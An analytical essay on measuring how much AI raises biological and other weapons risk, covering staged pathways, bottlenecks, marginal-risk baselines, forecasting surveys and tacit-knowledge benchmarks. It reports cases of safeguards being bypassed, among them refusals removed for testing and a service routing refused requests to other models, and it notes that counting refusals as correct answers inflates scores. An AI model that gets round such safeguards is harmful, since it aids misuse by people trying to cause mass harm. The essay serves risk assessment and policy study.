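Lack of skill is only one barrier to making a weapon. Analysts compare it with the others by examining each stage of the acquisition pathway. Governments used this method long before AI became a concern, partly to decide where controls would do the most good.

### From state programmes to chatbots

An early account of the barriers to acquiring a weapon is the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for Congress of how states might acquire nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its main table lists the barriers for each type: materials, trained people, design knowledge, equipment, cost, and turning the product into a usable weapon.

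Controls are more useful on steps that states find slow or difficult without outside help than on steps that rely on common equipment and know-how. For example, a state does not need a supercomputer to design a first-generation atomic bomb, so the Office of Technology Assessment thought that strict limits on computer exports would achieve little compared with limits on the technology for making fissile material. It also asked what signs of each step an outside observer might detect, since a step that is easy to complete may still be hard to hide.

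In the study, the main obstacle differed by weapon. For nuclear weapons it was getting the material, though the staff also needed a wide range of expertise and "skillful systems integration". For biological weapons, the table describes trained people as widely available and places the main challenge after production. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others later disputed this account of biological weapons. The study also concerned states, which can hire industrial staff and build plants, so we can infer little from its description of trained people as "widely available" about a few people without a laboratory.

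The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies for a way to judge which new capabilities in synthetic biology deserved most concern. The resulting report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), assesses capabilities on four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the work requires of the people doing it, and how well society could prevent or limit the harm. The report also names the "bottleneck or barrier" to each capability and the scientific developments that could remove it.

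The committee also identified which of those developments commercial demand would probably drive. A barrier can fall because drug companies want a cheaper process, even if no one is trying to make a weapon. The National Academies called their ranking a snapshot and advised the government to keep monitoring the barriers.

Some earlier analyses divided the path to a weapon into explicit stages. In a 2016 National Defense University exercise, described in the National Academies' *Selected Prior Analyses Used to Inform the Framework*, participants worked along a diagram of weapon development and marked where gene editing would make a difference. Sandberg and Nelson drew up a "risk chain" in 2020. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes it as running from a bad or misguided intention to an idea, then to biological data, a physical product, testing and finally release.

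In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, applied the method to AI. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose explained that they had gone through each step, from malicious intention to release, to make a more specific case about where AI tools could contribute. They hoped this would show where someone could intervene. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reused Nelson and Rose's diagram in the second International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Labels on the diagram show the tasks that a general-purpose model could help with and those that specialised biological software could help with.

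OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test built on five stages: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (getting materials), magnification (making more of the product), formulation (preparing it) and release (using it). OpenAI wrote long-form questions for these stages with Gryphon Scientific, whose own rubric had covered the whole technical pathway. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked that model's grading against an expert's.

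The 1993 congressional study assessed how hard each stage would be for a state and how visible it would be. OpenAI's questions test whether a model can give correct information about each stage. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether a person could complete the stage or how likely someone would be to notice.

### Barriers, bottlenecks and controls

A bottleneck is the barrier that currently limits success most, although the National Academies used "bottlenecks and barriers" almost as one phrase. Easing the other barriers changes little while the bottleneck remains. If a bakery's oven holds only twenty loaves, a faster mixer will not produce more bread. Once the baker buys a bigger oven, the mixer may become the bottleneck.

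The bottleneck also depends on who is trying. A trained biologist with no money faces the same list of barriers as a rich group that lacks a biologist, but is stopped by different ones. Referring to a single bottleneck in biological weapons can therefore mislead.

A deliberate control is a barrier that someone put in place on purpose. The usual example is order screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests so that they don't supply material for a weapon. The difficulty of laboratory work is a barrier that nobody designed, and nobody can restore it if a machine makes the work easy. But a government can tighten a deliberate control or add a new one at a different stage.

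Controls also have weaknesses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) acknowledged that export controls make proliferation harder but cannot block it completely. The National Academies warned that controls based on lists of known agents would not be enough for synthetic biology. In the United States, according to CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, research oversight works mainly through federal funding, which leaves gaps for privately funded work.

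### The arithmetic of stages

Suppose an attempt has *n* stages and fails unless every one succeeds. The overall chance of success is then

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

where p1 is the chance of completing the first stage, p2 is the chance of completing the second for someone who has completed the first, and so on. Each number after the first is a conditional chance, because it applies only to those who got that far.

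The table works through an invented example with four stages, A to D.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Tool eases B only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tool eases D only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tool doubles every chance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.004 | about 1 in 3,100 |

Raising stage B from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the overall chance of success by five. An experiment limited to stage B would correctly show a large effect, but 9,999 in 10,000 attempts would still fail, because almost none get past stage D.

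The formula also gives a more exact meaning to "bottleneck". A fivefold improvement has the same proportional effect at any stage. Stage D is the bottleneck because it has so much room to improve and because it limits the overall chance, which could not exceed 1 in 500 even if a tool made A, B and C certain.

The same calculation applies to controls. A screening system that stops nine in ten attempts divides the overall chance of success by ten. That would more than offset a tool that doubled the chance of success at each of three other stages, which would multiply the overall chance by eight.

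In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson used this kind of model to ask who the attacker would be. They assumed that the steps are independent and that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones. With many steps, the attacker is likely to be a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely attackers.

Suppose ten strong groups each have a 90 percent chance of success at each step, and ten thousand weak groups each have a 20 percent chance. With eight steps, we would expect about four successes among the strong groups and almost none (0.03) among the weak. With four steps, we would expect between six and seven among the strong and 16 among the weak. Removing steps therefore raises the total risk and also changes which groups a government should watch.

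### Where simple multiplication goes wrong

The formula is a rule of probability, so it always holds if the chances are conditional. Mistakes come from estimating each stage separately and multiplying the results as though the stages were independent.

Stages often share a cause of failure. Suppose one group in ten is competent and has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four stages, while the other nine have no chance at any. An analyst who looked at each stage separately would find that 9 percent of all groups would pass it, and would multiply the four rates to get about a 1 in 15,000 chance of passing all four. The true figure is about 1 in 15, a thousand times higher, because a group that passes the first stage has shown that it is one of the competent ones.

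This error makes an attack look less likely than it is. It also means that whatever separates competent groups from the rest deserves more attention than any single stage. Skill may be one such factor and secrecy another. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large, clandestine nuclear programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much as the cheapest open one. Hiding makes it harder to buy equipment, hire people and test the results, so it lowers the chances of success at many stages at once.

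Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. An article from NDU Press (2018), the National Defense University's press, used the investor Warren Buffett's argument about nuclear terrorism. If the chance of a successful attack is 10 percent a year for 50 years, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent. The calculation is right, but the conclusion depends on the annual chance being 10 percent and staying the same throughout.

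If a group has a 10 percent chance of completing a stage of making a weapon each time it tries, and can try ten times, it has about a 65 percent chance of getting through. The stage is a weak barrier if a failed try takes little time or money and the group can see that it has failed, but a much stronger one if a failure uses up the group's money or alerts the police. Few published estimates for single stages specify how many tries are assumed.

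A barrier also matters less if there is a way around it. Making fissile material was the hardest part of a nuclear programme, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that buying stolen material could be many times cheaper, so it worried about leaks from the former Soviet Union. Guarding the existing stores preserved the barrier, and as of 1993 the office reported no reliable evidence that anyone had smuggled out a militarily significant quantity.

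In its work on synthetic biology, which the National Academies summarise, Gryphon Scientific first asked whether the new technology could produce a given threat at all, then whether it offered any advantage over other ways of producing it. A new technique may add nothing if an older route is easier. Similarly, closing one route achieves little if another is about as easy.

Looking at one stage at a time works least well for general-purpose AI, because a chatbot can answer questions about every stage, while a new laboratory machine usually helps with one task. In the table above, a tool that doubled the chance of success at every stage did more than one that made stage B five times easier. Analysts who tested the first tool at a single stage would see a modest effect and could easily dismiss it.

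OpenAI found that its open models, along with competing ones, seemed able to bring together relevant information across all five stages once it had removed or bypassed their refusals. The Belfer Center at Harvard says that language models, biological data and modern manufacturing are each useful alone, but together they can turn a digital design into a physical product. Neither source shows that the chance of *completing* every stage has gone up. Information may be a large part of one stage and a trivial part of another, so the effect of models could vary greatly between stages.

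### Putting numbers on the stages

A staged model can produce almost any overall probability of success, depending on the chance assigned to each step. Kwok describes an argument by the political scientist John Mueller, who drew on Michael Levi's list of 20 steps to a terrorist nuclear explosion, where failure at any step would end the attempt. Mueller argued that each step might be possible, but that the chance of completing all of them could be close to zero. Someone with no data could find either a one-in-three or a nine-in-ten chance per step reasonable, but the first gives an overall chance of about 1 in 3.5 billion and the second about 1 in 8.

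Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. They concluded that such figures are misleading because there is too little history to check them against. They would still use the models, but to find out where experts disagree and what to study next. They also wanted more work on how terrorists adapt their plans to security measures, which a fixed list of stages leaves out.

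*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a fuller model for AI, limited to individuals and groups of up to five people trying to start an epidemic. The model has six quantities: how many people there are of each type, what share could do the laboratory work, how many would be stopped by others, how many would try, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die. Including the number who would try is useful because people discussing barriers usually assume that someone will try.

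Righetti considered a future AI that made another 10 percent of science graduates able to do the laboratory work and helped produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, this would raise the yearly chance of an attack causing an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. The number of people with the ability rose elevenfold, but the risk rose only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumed most of the newly able people would be less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack.

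Righetti's 1 percent figure was highly uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to about 13 percent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave median estimates of 0.1 percent before and 0.6 percent after. They roughly agreed with Righetti on the relative increase in risk, but they had all read the report before giving their estimates, so this isn't independent confirmation.

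Many of the experts Righetti interviewed also thought that no single hard step currently blocks every attempt, and that removing one would not make attempts certain to succeed. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Righetti adds that removing more than one barrier can multiply the risk. The experts' agreement was only moderate, though, and Righetti rated the evidence on the hardest steps as limited.

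### The work of joining the stages

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes a more basic objection. It argues that most assessments look at the beginning of the process, where a lone actor or small group designs an agent, and treat success there as success overall. To become a weapon, the agent has to survive several further stages, each of which needs different expertise and can ruin the product. Both the American and the Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome, and some agents failed partway through.

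Her larger point is about the work of connecting the stages, which she calls integration. Someone has to make the results of one stage fit the needs of the next, keep people and supplies available at the right time, and notice when an earlier decision is causing a later failure. This depends on management as well as science, and secrecy makes it harder. Integration took a long time at the Stepnogorsk plant, even with the designers' help.

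A group that could complete every stage separately may still have a low chance of completing them in sequence, because the formula's conditional chance of success at stage C depends on whether stage B produced something that C can use. An assessor who tests B and C separately, with good starting materials each time, will miss this and set the overall chance too high. Ignoring shared competence makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger in practice.

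Export controls can slow a weapons programme even if it gets everything it wants, because it has to buy from scattered suppliers and the parts may not work together. It then has to do extra research, which exposes further gaps in its knowledge. There is a similar case for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, because even the threat of a visit can make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy records.

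Her description of the assessments is only partly fair, since OpenAI's questions and Gryphon's rubric both cover the pathway to its end. But questions about five stages do not test whether anyone can connect the stages. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations generally examine one tool at a time, although real work might combine several AI systems from beginning to end. They conclude that it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk.

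The usual reply is that her evidence comes from states, and a small group needs much less. A state wants a weapon that it can store, produce in quantity and rely on in war. A terrorist may need only one attack, and in Righetti's scenario the harm comes from contagion, so the attacker needs no stockpile. Some stages of the work are therefore smaller for a small group, and others are unnecessary. Five people in one room also have little organisation to manage. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed complex chemical work and built a bomb.

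The reply is right about scale, and the calculation with strong and weak groups shows how much a reduction in steps would favour weaker actors, but the reply is less convincing about skill. A small group still has to complete the remaining stages, with fewer people to cover the different kinds of expertise and nobody to ask when an early mistake appears late. The Norwegian case shows that one person can complete a long technical project, but it involved chemistry, where the material does not die or mutate between stages. The case was also selected after it had succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up.

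AI could also weaken the integration barrier. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI may reduce the obstacle posed by a lack of "absorptive capacity" (the ability to take in and use outside knowledge), especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can already link several tools and operate laboratory equipment. A model that follows a project from start to finish might catch a mismatch between two stages that a novice would miss. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that written advice can do this, since a novice can't tell good advice from bad and every laboratory differs. To settle this, researchers would have to follow people through several connected stages of harmless work, with and without AI, and record where they got stuck.

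## Uplift and the baseline it is measured against

Measuring uplift means comparing the world with a tool to the world without it. The same person cannot be in both at once, so an assessor can observe only one and has to estimate the other from a control group, history or expert judgement.

Capability is what a tool can do, while uplift is how much it adds to what a particular user could do without it. A satellite navigation device gives every driver the same directions. A visitor to the city may arrive an hour sooner because of it, though the gain is smaller if there is already a good map in the car. A taxi driver with twenty years' experience gains nothing. A high score on a biology test therefore shows capability but not uplift. Anthropic made this point after Claude beat experts on several such tests, writing that it also needed evaluations that involve real people and resemble the actual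 threat.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, even if the harm is unlikely, such as a virus in a locked freezer. Total risk, also called absolute risk, combines the chance of harm from all causes with how bad the harm would be. Uplift can be large while total risk stays low if hardly anyone wants to misuse the tool, and total risk can be high even when a new tool adds nothing to it.

### Gryphon's gain-of-function assessment

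Biosecurity analysts made comparisons of this kind well before chatbots. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. After the dispute over bird flu papers, the US government needed to know how much danger such research added, and Gryphon Scientific spent eight months on the question for the National Institutes of Health. Casagrande (2016) presented the results to the government's biosecurity advisory board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

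Gryphon measured the change in risk when a laboratory works with a modified strain of a virus instead of an unmodified one. For accidents, it multiplied the chance of an infection outside the laboratory, the chance that the resulting outbreak would escape local control, and the consequences if it did. It then compared the results for modified and unmodified strains. Gryphon chose unmodified strains as the baseline partly because many of the alternatives to the disputed research would use them. The baseline was therefore close to what scientists would have done instead, which is the comparison a funding decision requires. Gryphon also assessed the benefits against what other research could achieve.

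The baseline affected how alarming a result looked. Some modifications made a strain riskier than its natural version, but no riskier than a different natural strain that had already caused a pandemic. Casagrande also warned that the study examined traits one at a time although many are linked, so their risks may be too.

Gryphon assessed information risk separately. It asked whether knowledge from the research could help someone cause more harm than a natural pathogen would, and whether anyone had already published the methods. If they had, Gryphon counted the information risk as already realised, with none remaining. It also considered which groups had the ability and the motive to use the information.

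This rule is reasonable for decisions about future research, since stopping a new experiment does not withdraw an old paper. It works less well for AI because it treats information as either available or not, although Gryphon noted in its own tables that some published methods required trained skill. Under the 2016 rule, a chatbot that only repeated published work would add no risk. But people differ in whether they can find, understand and use published information, and OpenAI's main worry about GPT-4 was that it could find scattered public facts and explain them to a non-expert.

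### The origin of the word

The slides on risk refer to a "change in risk" and never to "uplift". The word's origin cannot be established. *Uplift*, a newsletter essay, says it came from biosecurity, where it was applied to technologies such as cheap DNA synthesis, but cites no example. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 does not use the word, but in January 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in a trial with biologists and students. This is an early dated use, though probably not the first.

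The word is also used for several different outcomes. In OpenAI's trial it meant better scores on a written task. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who had misused Claude, defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", but also calls it a "capability boost". A better plan on paper, a higher chance of success and greater actual harm are different outcomes, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

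### Marginal risk and open models

A similar idea developed in the debate over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers, and the developer can't withdraw it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it.

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to the risk that would exist without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces its use in this debate to a policy brief that proposed judging open models against closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure with six steps:

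1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Uplift usually concerns what a person can do, while an assessment of marginal risk also accounts for society's defences. If a model helps a fraudster write scam emails twice as fast, the fraudster has gained uplift, but the marginal risk is small if spam filters catch nearly all the extra emails.

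The results did not always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already caused harm there and good defences were hard to find. The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that individuals were running hacking campaigns that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

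On biological weapons, they noted that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. They reviewed seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They added that these six were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient to show that open models increased the risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* later made a similar call for both a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust test of that account.

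This standard leaves unclear what to do while the evidence is missing. A lack of proof that a model adds risk is weak reassurance if hardly anyone has looked, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Waiting for evidence is also more dangerous with open weights, because a release can't be reversed if the evidence arrives later. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their procedure as a complete rule for releasing models. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks or to deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

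### Difference, ratio and expected harm

Suppose a person who tries to do something harmful has a chance *p0* of succeeding without a tool and *p1* with it. There are two simple ways to express the uplift:

difference = p1 − p0

ratio = p1 / p0

If *N* people try, and each success does an amount of harm *H*, then

added expected harm = N × (p1 − p0) × H

Expected harm is an average over many imagined repetitions. An expected harm of ten deaths a year could mean ten deaths every year, or a thousand deaths once a century.

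The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that each success kills 1,000 people.

| Who tries | N | p0 | p1 | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few novices | 50 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.099 | about 50 |
| Experts | 2 | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Many novices | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.099 | 990 |

The tool makes a novice a hundred times more likely to succeed, yet 999 novices in 1,000 still fail. It only doubles an expert's chance, but two experts add four times as much expected harm as fifty novices. If there are a thousand novices instead, they add more than the two experts. A study that measures only *p0* and *p1* can't show which group adds more expected harm, because that also depends on how many people are in each group.

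*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. Ratios are also hard to interpret when the baseline success rate is very low or high. If nobody in the group without the tool succeeds, the measured ratio is infinite or undefined, and for someone who already has a 50 percent chance of success, the ratio cannot exceed two.

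In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, but by less than one percentage point. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the added damage at roughly $100 billion. The reviewers' median estimates rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths, an increase half as large. The uncertainty is much larger than that disagreement, since Righetti's 90 percent range for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

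The formula assumes the tool changes only the chance of success. A tool can also lead more people to try, or let them do more damage. If fifty more novices try because a chatbot makes the task look easy, expected harm doubles even if *p1* equals *p0*. Righetti allowed for some of this by assuming that science graduates able to make a virus would be twice as likely to try once AI could help with planning and laboratory work. A trial that assigns the task to its participants can't detect an increase in attempts, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

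### When the baseline includes last year's model

By 2026, most people already had access to AI, so assessors could compare a new model either with a world without AI or with one that already had older models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and the post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they referred to. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list other possible baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

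To see how much the choice of baseline can matter, suppose a group had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success before AI and each new model raises that chance by half.

| Models released | Chance in 10,000 | Added by the latest model | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 19.2 | 56.7 |

If each of ten successive models raised a group's chance of success by half, a company that accepted any increase up to that size would approve all ten, and the group would end up nearly 58 times as likely to succeed as at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth, above all for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once the total increase becomes too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls it a "boiling frog"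 problem. A limit on the absolute increase per model would slow the growth, but with enough models the total would still pass any level.

Rules that depend on the most capable model of the day have a related weakness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the strictest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones and much lighter checks for those well below them. Under such a rule, the same model could need the strictest checks if released one year and the lightest if released two years later.

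Still, the post-AI baseline is the right one for some decisions. If an equally helpful open model is already on thousands of computers, withholding a second one may prevent very little. The pre-AI baseline shows how much AI has raised the risk altogether, which a government needs to know when deciding what to spend on defences. That baseline is becoming harder to measure because fewer people work without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, then adds the effect of language models. The method has no pre-AI baseline for scenarios in which an AI system escapes control, because that threat does not exist without AI.

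A 2026 forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk gives companies an excuse to keep building dangerous systems because others are doing so. Its example is a careless virus laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is just as careless, and accidents at the two are independent, the combined chance is 1.99 percent a month. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first, so its managers cannot use marginal risk, correctly calculated, as an excuse.

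Existing models reduce the marginal risk of a new one only to the extent that they could take its place. A would-be attacker asking for information may gain little from a second model, much as someone who already has a recipe gains little from another copy. Harm from bad medical advice, as Williams and colleagues point out, probably grows with the number of users, so a new model could add to it even if similar models exist. They add that two models with different strengths could be more harmful together than either is alone, so a second model could sometimes help even an attacker who already has one.

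Williams and colleagues are most critical of companies that lower their own safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, which several companies' policies allow. Justifying this requires knowing what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, but developers find it hard to assess even their own models' capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how, if companies also took into account the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

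### A tool that speeds up failure

Uplift can be negative. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong advice can leave a novice worse off than a search engine would, so that *p1* is below *p0*. A tool that makes attempts quicker, but no more likely to succeed, is a harder case.

Suppose a group has a 2 percent chance of success each time it tries and can try five times a year. Its chance of at least one success in the year is about 9.6 percent. A tool that halves the time needed for each attempt allows ten tries, which raises the yearly chance to 18 percent. If the tool's mistakes also halve the chance per try to 1 percent, the yearly chance falls back to 9.6 percent. A test that records only whether one attempt succeeds would miss the gain in the first case and make the tool look harmful to the user in the second, where the yearly chance is unchanged.

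The extra tries help only if each failure sets the group back little and the group can learn from it. Anthropic's misuse report describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. A test firing appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, so a count of successes would show no uplift. But the group may have reached its next attempt sooner than it would have without a model. Nobody outside the group knows how long the diagnosis would otherwise have taken, or whether the answer was right.

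### Help to experts

AI companies first designed their biological safeguards mainly with novices in mind. According to Anthropic, its 2025 models were far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so it aimed their safeguards mostly at content that could help novices recreate known weapons. It no longer gives that assurance for its newest models.

Novices and experts differ in every part of the formula. Potential attackers include far more novices than experts. Novices start with almost no chance of success, so a tool can multiply their chances many times over. Experts start with a much higher chance and are better at spotting bad advice, at least in their own field. They may also be able to do more harm if they succeed.

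The report's five biology cases, all from 2026, concern working scientists, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. One virus researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with the weakest Claude models, because safeguards blocked high-risk work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. In another case, a user had Opus 5, a stronger model, draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics.

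Neither case has a measured baseline. The virus researcher was at a credible institution, probably had access to samples, and might have done the same work later without Claude. An hour is very quick for a grant application, but that doesn't show that the experiments would go any better. By Anthropic's definition, which counts harm caused, the biology cases show no uplift so far, since the report describes no resulting harm. The report's estimate relies on the kind of task and the model's known abilities. That is sensible when nothing better is available, but it is closer to assessing capability than to measuring uplift.

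A third case shows why the baseline matters even when a safeguard works. Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on virus research. The request came through a service for life scientists, whose developers later set it up to use other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. The effect of Anthropic's refusals therefore depended on how good those models were. If they were much weaker than Claude, the researchers got worse help, but if they were nearly as good, the refusals mainly changed which company provided it.

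In the remaining two cases, which involved toxins and venoms, the filter let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. It was meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these users were specialists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone can't separate the medical uses from the harmful ones, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to users they have checked. This would protect against unknown experts better than against trusted ones who turn out to be dangerous.

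Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A state programme also doesn't fit easily into a formula for *N* people who each try once. States have built weapons without AI, given enough time, so *p0* may already be high for a determined state. In that case the ratio will be close to one however much the tool helps, and the uplift is better measured in months or years saved.

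### The 2025 forecasting survey

Most studies of uplift measure only the difference AI makes to a task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of absolute risk. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

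| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row include measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions. These safeguards would remove most of the increase without making the laboratory work harder. This is possible because DNA screening acts at a different stage from the one AI had made easier.

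The 0.3 percent is a forecast for 2028 with nothing assumed, so it already includes some chance that AI will reach the level in question. Using the first two rows as *p0* and *p1* gives a ratio of five, which may therefore be too low. If a forecaster gave these two answers and thought that chance was 10 percent, their estimate of the risk *without* the capability would have to be about 0.17 percent, which makes the ratio nine. The ratio could also overstate the effect of the capability, because a world in which AI passes the virology test probably differs in other respects too, such as having better laboratory machines, and forecasters may have included the effects of those differences in the 1.5 percent.

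The ratio is similar to Righetti's, but the two results are not independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped Righetti run a survey. We would expect such an epidemic about once in 330 years at 0.3 percent a year, and about once in 67 years at 1.5 percent. We will not soon learn from experience who was right, since ten years without an epidemic is the most likely outcome at either rate.

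Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check, and the participants did badly on them. Most expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 percent. But the experts might instead have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had assumed, because AI had matched the top team so soon.

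## Tacit knowledge as test questions for AI models

The virology test in the forecasting survey is one of several written exams that evaluators use to judge what a model knows about practical laboratory work. These exams matter to OpenAI because it suspects that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). But a language model can only take a test made of questions and checkable answers, so evaluators needed a version of tacit knowledge that someone could write down.

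### OpenAI and Gryphon's questions

OpenAI built one such test with Gryphon Scientific. It has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, spread over the five stages from planning to release. OpenAI defines a "tacit knowledge" question as one that is obscure to anyone outside the field, so answering it means tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people who do the work. It defines a "troubleshooting" question as one that is obscure to anyone who hasn't tried the protocol.

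A harmless question of the first type might be which ingredient a famous bakery changed after it published its recipe. One of the second type might be why loaves made from that recipe tend to collapse. OpenAI has never published the real questions, so a model can't have learned the answers from a published copy of the test.

The experts who took the test did not do especially well. When OpenAI tested its o1 model, it gave the median expert's score as 57 percent, or about 34 of 60 questions. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent. The experts reached 80 percent only as a group, when their most common answer to each question was counted. Random guessing would give 25 percent.

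This pattern suggests that the knowledge is scattered, with each specialist knowing part of it. It also means that the most common expert answer disagreed with the answer key on about 12 questions. On those questions, the key may contain knowledge that few people have, or a result from one laboratory that would not occur in another. The second possibility is serious because results in biology depend so much on local conditions.

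In August 2025, every model that OpenAI compared beat the 63 percent mark, but none reached the experts' joint score of 80 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a score of 84.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-priced model of three, which is about two and a half questions above the joint score.

However, the 84.1 percent counts every refusal as a correct answer. Models often decline these questions, and OpenAI doesn't want to mistake caution for ignorance. But this means a model can score higher by refusing more, without knowing more. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent on the answers it gave and 83.8 percent with refusals and evasive answers counted as correct, a difference of about 11 questions. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the jump in its scores on those tests to safety training.

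OpenAI also thinks the test may be saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between strong models. By September 2026 it was considering retiring two of its four laboratory tests for this reason.

### Published and unpublished procedures

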